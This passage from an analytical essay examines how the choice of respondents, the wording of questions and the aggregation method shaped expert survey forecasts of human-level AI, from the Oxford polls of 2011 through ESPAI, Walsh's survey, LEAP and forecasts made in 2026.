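A later survey confirmed the gap but did not explain it. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of attendees at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Two were large mainstream conferences, ICML and IJCAI. The third, on human-level AI, combined the annual AGI conference with two smaller events. The researchers approached attendees at random and, avoiding the term "AGI", asked when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. They received 119 complete responses from the mainstream conferences and 45 from the human-level AI conference.

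Attendees of the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates and narrower ranges than mainstream conference attendees, even after adjustment for occupation, region and gender. If the published estimates use natural logarithms, as is usual, the human-level AI attendees expected AI that could do 90% or 99% of all tasks in roughly half the time that similar people at mainstream conferences did. For AI that could do half of all tasks, the gap was smaller, about a third less time, and could more easily be due to chance.

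Gruetzemacher and colleagues also made a crude check of whether overconfidence affected the results. Of 157 experts, 41 had given a probability of 0% or 100% to at least one near-term event, such as the arrival of a certain kind of self-driving car. Taking this into account barely changed the difference between the conferences. This is some evidence against the idea that AGI enthusiasts are just careless forecasters, but it doesn't show whether the difference comes from selection or expertise.

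The conference people attended also did little to predict their individual forecasts. Conference, occupation, region and gender together explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in the year by which people thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Forecasts differed far more among people at the same conference than average forecasts differed between conferences.

### The 2011 conference audience

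The Oxford survey from January 2011 seems to contradict this. Its respondents had chosen to attend a conference on machine intelligence, yet their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, the same as TOP100's.

The survey's stricter definition of HLMI probably made the dates later, and only eight of the 35 respondents worked in AI or robotics. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, nearly half of the 60 participants in a poll at that year's AGI conference in August expected AGI before 2030. The earliest 50% date that Sandberg and Bostrom recorded in Oxford seven months earlier was 2030. The August poll used a different question, and some people criticised its structure, but wording alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. Belonging to the community that is trying to build human-level AI may affect people's dates much more than being interested in it does.

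The 2011 survey could also suggest that a person's field makes little difference. AI Impacts read it as showing that computer scientists and other academics held similar views, but added that it had not looked into this in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom compared philosophers, AI and robotics researchers, other computer scientists, and people from the rest of academia and business. They reported no significant differences in expertise, in predictions of whether IBM's Watson computer would win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, or in views on who would develop HLMI, what form it would take or what its consequences would be. Their list of comparisons does not include predicted dates for HLMI.

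With six or eight people in each group, a comparison of their dates would have revealed only very large differences. Everyone in the sample had also chosen to attend the same conference, so comparing their dates could not show how far they differed from those of researchers who did not attend.

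## Did broader surveys of AI researchers give later dates?

At first they did. Surveys in 2016 and 2017 that recruited people who had published AI papers, instead of conference audiences, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2061, two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's pooled date of 2040. Selection bias may not account for all of that gap, because most of the later surveys also changed the question, and rewording can move the answers by more than two decades even when the same kind of people answer.

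### Walsh's survey

The fairest comparison is the survey Walsh ran in January and February 2017 to test his conjecture that researchers outside AGI would be more cautious. He kept Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and asked for the same three dates. He surveyed 200 AI researchers who had published at two selective AI conferences, and 101 robotics experts drawn from authors at a leading robotics conference and Fellows of a professional society for robotics. He also surveyed 548 readers of an article about a program that had beaten top poker players, published in *The Conversation*, a news site for academics' writing.

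| Walsh's groups | People | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The AI experts' 50% date was 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's pooled date and 11 years later than the date from TOP100, their group of highly cited authors. Removing the AGI attendees from the earlier poll would reduce the 21-year gap by only eight to ten years.

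Other differences could explain some of the rest. Walsh ran his survey about four years later, and predicted dates tend to move later over time. He also asked about HLMI last, after respondents had judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation, which may have reminded them of jobs that would be hard to automate. Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, opened with a question about promising research methods.

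Walsh's answer options were also coarser: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". He got the figure of 2061 by interpolating between 2050 and 2075, so the AI experts' real median could be several years earlier or later. The experts' 90% dates are even less certain. They fall after 2100, the last year offered, so they depend on an unstated assumption about what "after 2100" meant.

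Walsh pointed out that Müller and Bostrom's respondents came closest to his non-experts. This is a weaker criticism than it seems, because his non-experts were not representative of the public. They had chosen to read a story about AI and then fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts had estimated that people outside AI expected human-level machines decades later than AI researchers did, whereas these readers expected them two decades earlier, most likely because of self-selection.

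### The 2016 survey and its stricter target

The best-known of the broader surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. For the first round, she and her colleagues invited everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 352 people responded, or 21%. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI arriving within 45 years, or by 2061.

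Inviting every recent author removes one of the filters critics complained about, because people didn't have to be interested in AGI to be on the list. But selection can't explain all of the 21 years between this date and Müller and Bostrom's, because the two surveys defined human-level AI differently. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say that ESPAI's HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom's definition required a machine only to match a typical human in most professions and set no limit on its cost, so a machine could satisfy it decades before satisfying ESPAI's.

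Gruetzemacher and colleagues provide a rough idea of how much a stricter target matters, because in 2018 they asked the same people about several targets. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI systems could do half of all paid human tasks within 10 years, 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. So the step from 90% to 99% added 25 years, more than the whole gap between the 2016 ESPAI and Müller and Bostrom's poll. "Most professions" is probably nearer to the 90% target, and "every task" is beyond the 99% one. (About a quarter of these respondents came from the conference on human-level AI, whose attendees gave earlier dates, so a purely mainstream sample would have given somewhat later ones.)

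### How much wording can move a date

Wording had an even larger effect in ESPAI. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The two targets are nearly the same. HLMI should come at about the same time or later, because occupations are made up of tasks and HLMI requires machines to do all of them. The table shows what respondents predicted in each round.

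| ESPAI round | 10% date, HLMI | 50% date, HLMI | 50% date, full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast dates for full automation were between 69 and 104 years later than those for HLMI. Selection can't explain this gap, because people from the same sample received the questions at random.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the automation question produced later dates than the HLMI question. Before answering the automation question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automating all of them look harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks",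 or they may have predicted when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The form of the answer also affects the date. Half of ESPAI's respondents named years for three fixed probabilities, as in the Oxford polls, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. In 2023 the first group's 50% date was 2040 and the second group's was 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which format gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally. The combined date is therefore later than the Oxford format alone would have given.

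The surveys also combined people's answers differently. Müller and Bostrom took the median of the years people named. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 60%, 50% and 10%. The median of their 50% dates is 2040, but their average probability for that year is only 40%, so the averaging method gives a later date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the curve-fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

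Averaging can also make the earliest dates earlier, because a few people who give high near-term probabilities raise the average. This may be why ESPAI's 10% date in 2016 was 2025, while that of Walsh's AI experts was 2035, even though both groups had a 50% date of 2061 and ESPAI's target was harder to reach. The agreement on 2061 therefore seems to be partly a coincidence.

Walsh's result is the better evidence of selection because he held the definition constant, but even in his data the AGI attendees account for less than half of the gap. ESPAI's broad sample gave a late date, 2061, in response to a demanding question, but nobody asked that sample Müller and Bostrom's question in 2016.

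### The series up to 2023

The 50% date hardly moved for six years. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and got 2060. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Zhang's team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so their date isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's. The 2022 ESPAI went back to the original wording and also got 2060.

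In the October 2023 round, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both appeared since the previous round. Grace and colleagues had also widened the survey from two venues to six, which could have changed the result by changing who answered. To check, they looked separately at respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and found that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

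The forecasts for narrower achievements moved much less. For 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the 50% dates came forward by one year on average, and 11 moved later. It is odd that the date for HLMI, which requires AI to do every task, came forward by 13 years when the dates for particular tasks barely changed. Perhaps respondents had no detailed model of how AI gets from these tasks to HLMI, so their HLMI dates followed the general mood more than their other answers did.

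### Who answers a broad survey?

A survey can invite a broad group of researchers and still get unrepresentative answers. In 2023 Grace and colleagues reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%, compared with 29% for Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 group. If half of those who answered expected HLMI by a given year, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. Having thousands of answers reduces random error, but not the error from people not responding for reasons connected to their views.

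One commenter on Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, thought this likely because many AI researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk and might never have opened the survey. That mainly matters for the questions on risk, but it could also affect the dates if unconcerned researchers expect HLMI later.

Grace and colleagues took some precautions that the Oxford pollsters hadn't. They described the survey only vaguely in the invitation, so that people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on its subject. They also offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. Payment should reduce selection bias as well as raise the response rate, because it gives people with no interest in the future of AI a reason to answer.

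AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Senior researchers were therefore underrepresented, but neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on when people expected HLMI. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others did, but if their share of the sample were wrong by 20 percentage points, the average date would move by only about two years.

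These checks are reassuring about the traits the researchers could measure, but they can't show whether people who answered held different opinions from people with the same citation count and background who didn't. At least one researcher, former AAAI president Thomas Dietterich, refused to answer because he objected to the framing of the questions, much as Dreyfus had done with Müller and Bostrom's poll.

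AGI enthusiasts may not always be keener to respond. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report completion rates of 37.5% for the mainstream conferences and 50.6% for the one on human-level AI, which would fit the pattern in Müller and Bostrom's poll. But their counts, 119 of 286 and 45 of 120, give rates of 42% and 37.5%. By those counts, attendees of the human-level AI conference were slightly less likely to finish the survey.

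A broad survey of AI researchers is also biased by who chooses to go into AI, so even a perfect sample of the field would lean optimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still lists the overrepresentation of optimists among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

### Forecasts in 2026

The newest large panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives later dates than the 2023 ESPAI, though most of its members aren't AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, runs the panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a "carefully chosen panel of 339 experts" from industry, academia and policy. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts only 63 computer scientists among the 277 experts who answered one early round, along with 57 people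 from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert's date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, gave 2047.

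These dates are conditional, which makes them earlier than the experts' overall forecast. The institute first asked for the chance that most LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. Combining the two median answers gives a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% between those years. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but the unconditional date is clearly later than 2050. Panelists also had to predict when their colleagues would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be some time after it did.

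Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. However, Metaculus uses its own definition of AGI, and anyone can take part.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, a far more demanding target than Müller and Bostrom's HLMI. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029.

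They changed their minds because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues are at least as self-selected as the AGI conference audiences of 2012. But AI Impacts' argument about optimists applies to forecasts that rest on personal judgement, and this group published much of its working. They extrapolated several trends, most of which put the first milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A critic can dispute the trends or METR's estimate without guessing how optimistic the forecasters are. Selection still matters to some extent, because the group chose which models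 to build and how much to trust them.

### Have broad samples caught up with the AGI attendees?

The AGI attendees in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave 2040 as the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. ESPAI's respondents gave 2061 in 2016 and 2047 in 2023. Those who answered in Müller and Bostrom's format in 2023 gave 2040, and for a harder target. LEAP's experts have not come as close to that date, but they were answering a different question and most of them don't build AI. Among published AI researchers, at least, much of the gap with the AGI attendees had closed by 2023.

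This makes the AGI attendees' forecast look better than it did in 2016. Researchers with no special tie to AGI, who had seen ten more years of progress, had moved most of the way to the same date. This shift doesn't prove the date was right, because the 2023 figure is also only a forecast, and the same news and famous predictions may have influenced everyone.

AI researchers' move to earlier dates after ChatGPT does not make the early samples representative, because a representative sample has to reflect what the field thought at the time of the survey. A poll of delegates at one party's conference is a bad sample of voters even if that party goes on to win the election. The researchers who changed their dates after ChatGPT did not already hold the new ones in 2012.

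A broad sample can also be badly wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what had happened. One forecast came from the fourth round of ESPAI, in December 2024, which surveyed over 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years early, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

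Todd found that AI experts had mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress in their other forecasts too, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The heads of AI companies, who are not a representative sample, had been a little too optimistic but were more accurate than either group. Most of these forecasts were about benchmarks, revenue and other near-term results, so they don't settle when HLMI will arrive. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth.
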